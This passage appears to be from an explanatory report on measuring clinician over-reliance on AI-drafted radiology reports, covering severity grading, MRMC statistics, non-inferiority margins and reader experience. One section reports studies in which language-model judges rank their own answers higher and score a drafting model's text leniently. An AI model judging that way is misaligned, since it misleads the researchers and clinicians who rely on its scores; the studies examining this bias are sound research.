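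A plan is therefore poor evidence of severity, and this can change the conclusion of a reader study. Suppose independent clinicians judge 160 of the 400 planted errors in the invented study serious and the other 240 minor. Readers keep 20 of the serious errors and 120 of the minor ones. The overall error acceptance rate is still 35%, but it is 12.5% for serious errors and 50% for minor ones. Some readers may have noticed a harmless extra cyst and not bothered to delete it. The same overall rate would be far more worrying if readers had kept most of the serious errors.

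The clinicians who grade severity should see the error, the correct finding and the reason for the scan. They should not see the researchers' intended grade or how many readers accepted the error, because a mistake that nearly everyone missed may look excusable. Ideally, they finish grading before the readings begin, so the researchers can still replace trivial errors.

Grades should reflect what a doctor would do about a finding. RadMatch (Corbière et al.) uses four levels adapted from ACR guidance on urgent findings: critical, urgent, notable and routine. "Notable" covers findings that need follow-up, and everything above "routine" counts as significant. When a report and its reference differ on a finding, the error takes the higher level of their two statements, so missing a collapsed lung is as serious as inventing one, even though "no pneumothorax" is often a routine statement.

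Clinicians will disagree even when the severity levels are clear. Corbière and colleagues measured agreement on their benchmark with Kendall's τ, which compares how two raters rank the reports (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. A study should therefore use several graders and give the error acceptance rate at each severity level.

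### Language models as scorers

Many researchers now use a language model to assess a report by listing its differences from a reference report. RadMatch does this in separate steps, so that a person can trace each error to a pair of findings. With the open model Gemma 4 31B, its count of significant errors agreed with the radiologists' counts about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other (τ of 0.45 against 0.40). When all errors were counted, it agreed with the radiologists less than they agreed with each other (0.53 against 0.69). Newer models did not clearly help. Seven of the eight models the team tried, including GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on significant errors.

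A correlation of this kind can be fairly high even if the model finds few of the errors. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, tested a model that decides whether one report supports, contradicts or does not address each statement in another. Its scores correlated with expert error counts at τ = 0.573 on one set of chest X-ray reports and 0.398 on another. But counting the findings in both reports, without looking for errors, gave 0.288 and 0.261, because longer reports have more room for mistakes. If drafts lead to longer signed reports, a scorer that partly depends on length will report more errors in them even when readers have caught every planted error.

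Models are particularly weak at scoring omissions. Bologna and colleagues found that models detected most planted false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. On real chest X-ray reports, most models counted too many errors when experts had marked fewer than six and too few when experts had marked more. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) describes a breast imaging case in which GPT-4o concluded that a resident's report and the senior radiologist's version mentioned the same findings, although the resident had left out a benign mass.

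Models also penalise harmless edits. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, gave eight models 200 pairs of reports with clinically significant differences and 200 with only harmless ones. Seven of the models flagged more than 90% of the significant pairs, but the share of harmless pairs they correctly let pass ranged from 8% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 initially had the best balance. When the researchers asked for the differences to be found first and judged afterwards, its score on harmless pairs fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-5.1's rose from 42.5% to 69.5%. Researchers therefore have to test the exact model and instructions they plan to use. Readers often reword drafts, so a scorer that penalises harmless changes would count many good edits as errors.

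Three radiologists who reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed with only 75 of the 100 errors it had rated significant, which suggests that it exaggerates severity. However, the radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, so anchoring could have raised the confirmation rate. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that the figures measure how often reviewers accept RadMatch's decisions, not how well those decisions match an unaided reading.

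A model may also favour text like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it, and all eight models showed this bias. Since the answer was identical, its quality can't explain the gap. *CLExEval* (2026) also found self-preference in two older, smaller models. Even the strictest judge it tested passed nearly half of the answers that experts agreed had failed.

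Neither study used radiology reports. Bologna and colleagues looked for a related bias and saw no sign that GPT-4.1 was better or worse than other models at detecting errors it had inserted itself. But self-preference is a particular risk in a reader study, because only one condition's reports contain the drafting model's sentences. A judge that scores those sentences leniently would make the drafts look safer. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families, and it would be sensible to leave out the drafting model's own family.

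### When people still have to score

People should judge the outcome and severity of each planted error. The invented study has 400 readings with a planted error and 400 matched readings without a draft, so each assessor answers 800 short questions. At 30 seconds each, that takes less than seven hours. People are also needed when a signed report contains a finding that the reference lacks. A model that compares the two texts will mark it as an error, but the reader may have seen something real, and only the images or later tests can confirm that.

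Models are more useful for the slower job of finding the other changes between a draft and its signed report. For *RADAR*, GPT-4o listed the differences between preliminary and final reports, and a radiologist then rejected the wrong ones and added those it had missed. Several models can also provide a second opinion. *RadJEPA* (2026) compared three model judges with two human annotators on 500 reports, and its results support using the models' majority vote to complement human scoring.

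If a study has too many reports for people to score them all, people should score a random sample from each condition, and the researchers should publish how often the model's scores matched the human scores on each outcome. Suppose a model misses one in five surviving errors. If it does so in both conditions of the invented study, the measured error acceptance rate falls from 35% to 28% and the unaided rate from 10% to 8%, so the excess shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20. If it misses them only in reports that began as AI drafts, the excess shrinks to 18 points.

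## Statistical analysis and sample size

Suppose that ten readers each edit the same 20 drafts, that each draft contains one planted error, and that 60 of the 200 errors remain in the signed reports. The error acceptance rate is 30%, but other readers and other errors would have given a somewhat different figure. The simplest formula for the uncertainty treats the 200 decisions as independent, which makes the study look about twice as precise as it is.

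The decisions are not independent because they come from only ten people and 20 errors. A hurried reader may leave in most of the errors, and nine of the ten readers may overlook the same faint nodule. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, lists the three sources of variation: case difficulty, reader skill, and how particular readers do on particular cases. Adding readers evens out the differences between readers, but they all still face the same 20 errors. Each source therefore has to be divided by its own sample size:

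standard error = √(variance between readers ÷ readers + variance between cases ÷ cases + remaining variance ÷ readings)

Suppose acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between readers and 20 points between cases. The variances are then 0.12² = 0.0144 and 0.20² = 0.04. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 30% has a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves 0.1556 for the third source of variance and chance.

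naive standard error = √(0.21/200) = 3.2 points

standard error with both sources = √(0.0144/10 + 0.04/20 + 0.1556/200) = 6.5 points

The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 36% with the naive formula, which treats the 200 readings as independent, and 17% to 43% with the fuller one. The 200 readings give about as much precision as 50 independent ones.

The analysis needs to allow for cases as well as readers. *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* (Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much clustering inflates a variance, 1 + (*n* − 1)γ, where *n* is the number of cases per reader and γ measures how alike one reader's results are. In the example, γ is 0.0144/0.21, or about 0.07, so the variance is 2.3 times the naive one and the standard error is 4.9 points. The rest of the gap comes from the cases that all ten readers share.

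The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for larger versions of the same study:

| | 20 planted errors | 40 planted errors | 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 readers | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 20 readers | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 40 readers | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

Doubling the cases helps slightly more than doubling the readers, because in this example the cases contribute more of the uncertainty. With ten readers, though, no number of cases could bring the standard error below 3.8 points.

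Real data show a similar effect. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 clinicians to judge the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and other information. The clinicians answered alone and then, one to two weeks later, reviewed their answers with an AI assessment. Across 800 pairs of answers, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 7.0 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent would give a 95% interval of 4.1 to 9.9 points. Hou and colleagues resampled both clinicians and patients and got an interval of 1.7 to 13.5 points, about twice as wide.

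### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

A common way to analyse MRMC studies is a model that Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain its current form. The model starts from one result per reader in each condition. In a study of over-reliance, this could be the share of planted errors in a reader's signed reports, first with wrong drafts and then without drafts:

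θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- θ̂ᵢⱼ is the observed rate for reader *j* in condition *i*.
- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the condition. The difference between the two values of τ is the excess error acceptance.
- Rⱼ is the reader's general tendency to make these errors, with or without a draft.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the reader-by-condition interaction, which is large if drafts mislead some readers much more than others.
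- εᵢⱼ is the remaining error. It comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's own inconsistency between one reading and another.

The last three terms are random, with an average of zero. What sets the model apart from a standard analysis of variance is that the errors εᵢⱼ are correlated, because the readers interpret the same cases. If the set happens to include many faint nodules, everyone's rate goes up. The model has three covariances, which measure how far two results move together:

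- Cov₁ applies to the same reader in different conditions.
- Cov₂ applies to different readers in the same condition.
- Cov₃ applies to different readers in different conditions.

For *r* readers who read every case in both conditions, the uncertainty of the average difference is:

variance of the difference = (2/*r*) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (*r* − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Here σ²(τR) and σ²(ε) are the variances of the interaction and the error. The variance of Rⱼ is missing because each reader serves as their own comparison. More cases reduce the error variance and the covariances but not σ²(τR), so if drafts affect readers very differently, only adding readers will help.

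Hillis and Schartz use data from five radiologists who read MRI scans of 114 patients with a suspected tear in the aorta. From these data, they calculate how many cases a new study would need for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve if the difference exists. A study with eight readers would need 134 cases, one with six would need 170, and one with five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would be too few.

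These figures are for studies that treat both readers and cases as random samples, so that the conclusions extend to other readers and cases. With five readers, the requirement falls from 213 cases to 126 if the conclusions apply only to those five readers, and to 166 if they apply only to those particular cases. A published study can therefore look large enough while supporting a much narrower conclusion than its audience assumes. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four or five readers for conclusions about readers in general. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual number as 4 to 10.

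### Logistic regression for single errors

The Obuchowski-Rockette model works with rates, and when a rate is close to 0% or 100%, its confidence interval can extend beyond that limit. *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, by Song, Xu and Xiong, lists this among the drawbacks of such methods for yes-or-no results. The five study layouts in Hillis and Schartz's program also don't include a rotation in which each reader sees each case only once.

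Mixed-effects logistic regression avoids both problems by modelling each decision separately. Let *p* be the probability that reader *j* leaves the error in case *k* in the signed report under condition *i*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + Cₖ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, while *p* stays between 0 and 1. The condition is a fixed effect, which the researchers want to estimate for its own sake. The reader effect Rⱼ and the case effect Cₖ are random effects, and the model estimates how widely each varies. Researchers can add terms for readers who are unusually influenced by drafts, or for cases with unusually misleading drafts.

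The model gives the effect of the condition as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread because similar odds ratios can describe very different changes in percentage points. If 10% of unaided readings and 30% of readings with wrong drafts contain the error, the difference is 20 percentage points and the odds ratio is 3.9. In *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, a comparison of monitors, an odds ratio of 3.99 corresponded to a rise in accuracy of four percentage points, from 94% to 98%. A study should therefore give percentages as well.

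The right way to convert the model's output back into percentages is to average the predicted probabilities over readers and cases. Song and colleagues warn that a common shortcut, setting the random effects to zero and converting the result, can be badly biased. Suppose that readers accept 5% of the easy errors and 55% of the hard ones, and that the study has equal numbers of each. The average acceptance rate is 30%, but the shortcut gives roughly 20%, which is the midpoint between the two rates on the log-odds scale.

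The software may also fail to find a stable solution when there are few readers. One alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of readers and cases from the study and recalculates the result. The bootstrap also needs enough readers and cases, and it fails when the acceptance rate is at an extreme. If readers caught every planted error, every resample would give an acceptance rate of zero, and the interval would have no width.

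Jacobs and colleagues propose a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior information from earlier research to make its estimates more stable. In their simulations it had lower errors than classical linear models, especially when there were few readers and they varied widely. This is an advantage if good earlier studies exist, but there are hardly any on over-reliance on full draft reports, so researchers studying it should show how much their results depend on the prior.

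Another option is *MRMCbinary* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a software package that uses conditional logistic regression. With two conditions, its basic test is equivalent to McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed in each direction. The package requires a fully crossed study.

### Several errors in one report

Decisions about errors in the same draft are not independent either, since finding one can make a reader suspicious of the rest.

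If the invented study had used 10 drafts with two errors each instead of 20 with one, the readers would still make 200 decisions. But if the variation between cases affects both errors in a draft equally, the second term of the formula becomes 0.04/10, and the standard error rises from 6.5 to 7.9 points. Correlation between a reader's two decisions on the same draft would raise it further.

Dental researchers face the same problem when they assess several teeth in one X-ray. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* assessed four teeth in each of 56 X-rays and estimated the uncertainty by leaving out one whole X-ray at a time and recalculating the results. A study of drafts can likewise leave out or resample whole cases. In a logistic model, researchers can add a random effect for each combination of reader and case, so that two errors in one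 signed report share it. Hou and colleagues used such a term to link each clinician's two answers about the same patient. Adding it changed their odds ratio from 1.49 to 1.92 but did not change their conclusion.

### Estimating the harm from wrong output

An analysis of overall accuracy has one effect for the AI, which averages over correct and incorrect output. To separate them, the model needs an interaction between the condition and the correctness of the AI:

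log-odds of a right answer = μ + *a* × shown + *b* × wrong + *c* × shown × wrong + Rⱼ + Cₖ

"Shown" is 1 if the reader saw the AI output and 0 otherwise, and "wrong" is 1 if the AI was wrong about the case, whether or not the reader saw its output. Showing correct output changes the log-odds by *a*, and showing wrong output changes them by *a* + *c*. If the same case has both a correct and a wrong draft, the model instead compares three conditions: no draft, correct draft and wrong draft.

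Hou and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong, so the overall gain of 7.0 points does not describe either case. They label this analysis exploratory and made no formal sample-size calculation.

A study designed around overall accuracy will usually be too small to measure the harm. Take 100 cases, with wrong AI output in 20. The overall effect draws on all 100 cases, but the harm draws on only 20, so if the effect varies equally among cases in both groups, the standard error of the harm is √5, or 2.2, times as large. The interaction compares the effect in 20 cases with the effect in the other 80, and its standard error is 2.5 times as large. Matching the precision of the overall effect would take 6.25 times as many cases. If *q* is the share of wrong output, the multiple is:

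cases needed ÷ cases needed for the overall effect = 1 ÷ [*q* × (1 − *q*)]

This gives 4 when half the output is wrong and 21 when 5% is wrong. It does not account for differences between readers, which adding more cases cannot reduce.

The interaction may still be easy to detect, because correct and wrong output usually have opposite effects and the difference between them can be large. But a significant interaction only confirms that readers do better with correct output than with wrong output, which is hardly in doubt. A hospital needs to know how much harm wrong output does, and this can be estimated only from the cases with wrong output.

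In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a significant benefit from AI suggestions but could not estimate over-reliance precisely. Thirteen family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, some with suggestions from an AI system. The share in which one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was right rose significantly with AI, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The AI also ran unseen in the other consultations, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it. Doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time when they could not see them and 55.8% when they could. This 17-point difference was larger than the benefit but not significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% interval 0.89 to 5.19). The interval includes both a slight decrease in the odds of agreement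 and a fivefold increase.

Even large studies can record very few harmful reversals. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments, corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI output, and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's, so the wrong answer cannot have come from the AI. That leaves 13 harmful reversals, or one per 100 assessments. Even if the assessments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7 per 100.

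Researchers can make the harm from inaccurate AI predictions a main outcome from the start. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) analysed the cases with inaccurate predictions separately. Using random effects for clinicians and patients, it compared clinicians working alone, clinicians shown the wrong prediction and clinicians told that the AI was abstaining. It also modelled missed and false diagnoses separately, which matters because an intervention can reduce one and increase the other.

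### What the area under the curve hides

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the most common outcome in MRMC studies. It is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. It therefore measures how well readers rank patients, regardless of the threshold they use to call a patient abnormal. But a signed report usually contains a decision and no score, and the patient's treatment depends on the decision.

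Changes in sensitivity and specificity can lead to a different conclusion from changes in the area under the curve. In the CT colonography study that Mallett and colleagues analysed, ten radiologists looked for polyps in 107 patients, both with and without computer-aided detection. With the software, one radiologist's sensitivity rose by 22 percentage points and specificity fell by 11, yet the area under the curve decreased. Another radiologist had no gain in sensitivity and a 4-point gain in specificity, but one of the largest increases in area.

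The scores caused much of the trouble. Radiologists rarely scored patients in whom they saw no polyp, so the researchers had to enter zeros, and zero became every reader's most common score. False alarms were so rare that a few of them determined the shape of the whole curve. When Mallett and colleagues raised one reader's scores for two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70, the area under the fitted curve rose from 0.84 to 0.96, even though greater confidence in a false alarm is worse performance. They concluded that sensitivity and specificity were more reliable for this kind of task.

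A gain in the area under the ROC curve can also be statistically significant when the gain in accuracy of yes-or-no decisions is not. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read 258 examinations. With AI, the area rose from 0.921 to 0.953 (p = 0.002). Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but this could have been chance (p = 0.061). The researchers had chosen the number of cases to detect a gain of 0.03 in the area, and yes-or-no decisions contain less information than scores. Like overall accuracy, the area combines cases where the AI was correct with cases where it was wrong.

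### Subgroup tests

Kwon and colleagues also found significant gains in the area under the curve for women with dense breasts, but this isn't evidence that the AI helps these women more than others. Of the 258 cases, 196 were dense and only 27 were known to be non-dense, so an equal effect in both groups would probably have been significant only in the dense group. A claim that the effect differs between groups needs a test of the difference, which is again an interaction.

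Such tests have low power when they compare groups of readers. If five of the ten readers in the invented study were residents and five were specialists, the standard error of the difference between their acceptance rates would be 9.4 points. The true difference would have to be about 26 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* compared sensitivity and specificity for three diseases, six tests in all. If AI made no difference to any of these measures and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%. Researchers should choose a few subgroups in advance and label any others exploratory.

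### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, as in the consultations with wrong AI suggestions and in the chest CT pilot. Hillis and Schartz therefore recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval rather than only stating whether a result is significant. If the interval includes differences that would matter to patients, the study cannot rule them out, regardless of the power stated in its protocol. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* reports, unusually, that an earlier revision of its protocol stated power above 90% without the assumptions needed to check the figure. With 29 negative cases, one expert's specificity was 65.5%, with a confidence interval from 47.3% to 80.1%.

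Researchers need a non-inferiority test to claim that drafts do little harm. They first choose a margin, which is the largest harm they would tolerate. They can make the claim only if the whole 95% interval for the harm lies below that margin. The margin should apply to excess error acceptance, because overall accuracy can hide the harm.

The margin should come from clinical consequences. In the earlier invented study, correct drafts cut readers' own errors by 9 percentage points. If one draft in ten is wrong, this prevents 8.1 errors per 100 reports. If an accepted draft error does three times as much harm as one of the readers' own errors, each point of excess acceptance costs 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in the same unit. An excess of 27 points would cancel the whole benefit, which is too generous a margin for a tool that is meant to help. Researchers who want to preserve at least half the benefit would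 set it at:

margin = 0.5 × 8.1 ÷ 0.3 = 13.5 percentage points

The table applies this margin to three possible results:

| Excess error acceptance | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | −4 to 16 | No significant harm, but harm above the margin is still possible |
| 6 points | 1 to 11 | Significant harm, but below the margin |
| 20 points | 15 to 25 | Harm above the margin |

The first study's result might be reported as safe, but only the second study supports a claim of non-inferiority. That claim depends on how often the tool errs. If 20% of drafts were wrong, the same calculation would give a margin of 6 points, and the second study would no longer support the claim. Researchers have to fix the margin and its assumptions before they see the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can be set so that almost any result passes.

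The sample size depends on the distance between the expected result and the margin. For 80% power, the standard error should be at most that distance divided by 2.8. If researchers expect an excess of 5 points, the distance is 8.5 and the standard error can be at most about 3.0. If the excess varies about as much as the acceptance rate in the first table, 20 readers and 100 planted errors would be too few, but 40 readers would be enough. For a test of whether a difference exists, the distance is the smallest difference that would matter clinically. Hillis and Schartz prefer this to the difference seen in a pilot, because a study sized for the pilot's estimate may miss smaller effects that still matter.

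### Checking a published analysis

Researchers have no agreed set of outcomes for these studies yet. The project behind COMET Initiative's *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* began work on one in June 2026 and is due to finish in July 2028. Its description calls accuracy measures "necessary but insufficient" for judging the safety of AI that works with a clinician. Until then, a few questions will expose most weak analyses:

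- Does the analysis treat both readers and cases as random? If not, do the conclusions stay with the readers or cases in the study?
- How many wrong drafts did readers see, and how many accepted errors does the main result rest on?
- Are the results for correct and wrong drafts separate, with percentages and confidence intervals for each?
- If drafts contained several errors, did the analysis keep errors from the same report together?
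- Did the researchers choose the main outcome, the subgroups and any margin before seeing the data?
- Could another statistician reproduce the sample-size calculation, and was it for over-reliance or for overall accuracy?
- If the study claims that drafts are safe, does the whole confidence interval for the harm lie below a margin with a clinical justification?

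## How reader experience and case difficulty change error acceptance

An average error acceptance rate can hide large differences between readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues that began with ten correct AI suggestions, 27 radiologists went on to rate 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a wrong suggestion. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging whose main categories run from no abnormality to probable cancer. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023) gives the size of each group and its experience of reading mammograms:

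| Experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| About 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at each experience level did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The gap between these two groups was about 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 39 points based on the published standard deviations. This interval doesn't account for variation between mammograms, and a different set of 12 mammograms might have produced a different gap.

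The suggestions did not come from a real AI system. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the radiologists used an interface that appeared to evaluate each image and displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that supposedly mattered. Each suggestion was a single category, so a radiologist who disagreed only had to choose another. Correcting a draft report requires finding the wrong sentence among several and rewriting it. The percentages therefore can't serve as estimates for drafts.

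These figures do not measure excess error acceptance either, because Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without AI for comparison. They compared mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones. The radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without AI, and correct suggestions probably raised the figures of around 80%. The experiment is good evidence that experience reduced the influence of wrong advice, but weaker evidence of how much harm the advice did.

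### False alarms in brain scans and limb X-rays

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. Both sessions included scans with and without AI, so practice affected both conditions.

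The AI's errors were real ones from an outpatient practice. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm, typically a loop or a normal widening in a vessel that the software had marked as an aneurysm. With three radiologists at each level of experience, each level gave 30 ratings of these spots under each condition. The table shows how many times they rated an aneurysm as certainly absent:

| Radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
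|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the residents' change was statistically significant. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false alarms with AI and for nine without it, so the AI's mistakes would have led to extra examinations. But the residents also gained the most from the AI, finding 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with it. Withholding the software from residents would prevent many of the false alarms but lose this gain.

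The three neuroradiologists appeared unaffected by the AI's errors, but their 30 ratings are too few to establish that neuroradiologists are immune. Kim and colleagues also tested each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed. Readers who reject a false alarm in an experiment may still include it in a signed report. Some of the more experienced readers said that in practice they might recommend follow-up for an AI finding they considered improbable, because of the legal risk of ignoring it.

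A third study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller difference. Its participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Each participant judged three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first answered alone, then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's verdict on whether anything was wrong and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations.

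On those nine, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When the AI was right, both groups improved by a similar amount, 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. The students therefore seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to take advice. However, the final accuracy figures for wrong advice come from only 53 student answers and 39 radiographer answers, so chance could easily explain the five-point difference between the two falls. Forty of the 94 participants also used a mobile phone, whose screen is poorly suited to finding fractures.

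### Who gains from AI among 140 radiologists

Experience mattered much less in a far larger study. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed the work of 140 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each of 15 findings was present, sometimes while seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers measured the benefit of AI by how much it reduced the average gap between a radiologist's estimates and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

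With AI, some radiologists came 1.4 points closer to the reference and others moved 1.3 points further away. None of years of experience, specialising in chest imaging or previous use of AI tools predicted who would gain. When the researchers combined all three characteristics to predict each radiologist's benefit, those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09 points and those predicted to benefit more gained 0.07.

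This finding is compatible with the mammography result because it concerns the average effect of AI, right and wrong output together. Suppose that the AI is right in 80% of cases. Right output raises beginners' accuracy by 10 points and wrong output lowers it by 40. For specialists, the figures are 3 and 12. The average effects are:

beginners: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0

specialists: 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0

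Experience would not predict the average benefit, although wrong output harms beginners more than three times as much as experienced readers. The aneurysm study fits this pattern, since the same three residents had both large gains and large losses. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) also argues, from earlier research, that the benefit and the risk are both concentrated in junior doctors.

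The voice-recording study by Hou and colleagues also combines right and wrong AI output when it reports accuracy gains by experience. AI raised accuracy by 8.0 points among less experienced clinicians and 6.0 among more experienced ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gain ranged from 13.3 points for postgraduate trainees to 3.3 for chief physicians. Across both groups, clinicians changed 24 of 102 correct answers to the AI's wrong answer, a harmful reversal rate of about 24%. To learn whether experience protects clinicians, researchers would have to compare that rate between the groups.

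Yu and colleagues analysed the size of the AI's errors, pooling all the radiologists. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' estimates were 0.7 points closer to the reference with AI than without it. When the AI was more than 80 points off, their estimates were 16.8 points further away. The accuracy of the AI's output was therefore a much better guide to its effect than the radiologist's professional background.

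### Years of practice and knowledge of the task

What counts as "experienced" also varies widely between the studies. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at the median of six years, so their less experienced half could include people with five years of practice. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced group had been reading mammograms for at most two months. A study that compares people with four and 12 years of experience could miss a real difference between beginners and everyone else.

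Years of practice are also only a rough measure of how well a reader knows a particular task. A radiologist with 20 years in bone imaging may know less about brain vessels than a neuroradiologist with four. In the breast-imaging study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, all the readers were residents, but the advanced group had completed a dedicated breast-imaging rotation. Early-stage residents chose the correct management in 77.3% of cases when the AI risk estimates were right and 45.3% when they were wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

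The rotation may have protected the advanced residents, but they were also further into their training, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The groups were also unequal to begin with. Even when the AI estimate was right, early-stage residents gave malignant cases the correct BI-RADS category only 44% of the time, which suggests that they lacked some of the knowledge needed to challenge a wrong estimate.

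Other studies mostly found the same pattern. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study, found that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and that those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with advice. Expertise also protected readers in a 2026 chest imaging study. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, cites two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong AI advice and one in which more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

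*AISIM*, a 2025 study that included general practitioners, trainee radiologists and two groups of qualified radiologists, is an apparent exception. When all three of the AI's top suggestions were wrong, seeing them nearly quadrupled the odds that a participant's answer matched them, and experience made no significant difference. But for one group of radiologists, the odds were about half those of the general practitioners, and the 95% interval for that ratio, 0.17 to 1.70, is consistent with both strong protection from experience and none.

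Combining studies doesn't solve the problem of small groups. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a 2025 systematic review, sorted readers from 13 studies into groups with under five, five to nine, and ten or more years of experience. Many studies contributed only one reader to a group, so that person's habits could be mistaken for an effect of experience. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, an October 2026 meta-analysis of lung nodule detection, found that AI raised sensitivity by 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. Its authors warn against comparing the two figures, since the studies defined "junior" differently and only one had separate results for senior readers.

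*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* studied AI-written text, which is closer to a draft report. Radiologists diagnosed 500 brain MRI cases with and without help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Junior radiologists changed 30.0% of their diagnoses and senior ones 21.2%. Across all the radiologists, about 19% of the changes were for the worse. If that share was similar in both groups, juniors made about 5.6 harmful changes per 100 cases and seniors about 4.0. But juniors may have had more errors to correct, so their higher rate of change is not in itself evidence of over-reliance.

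A study of drafts should therefore record each reader's years since qualification, training in the relevant specialty, and rough number of such examinations read in the past year. It should also measure each reader's accuracy without AI on a separate set of cases. Even readers with similar backgrounds can differ a great deal. In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, all 51 participants were high-school students, yet their rates of over-reliance varied widely.

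### Experience and the kind of error

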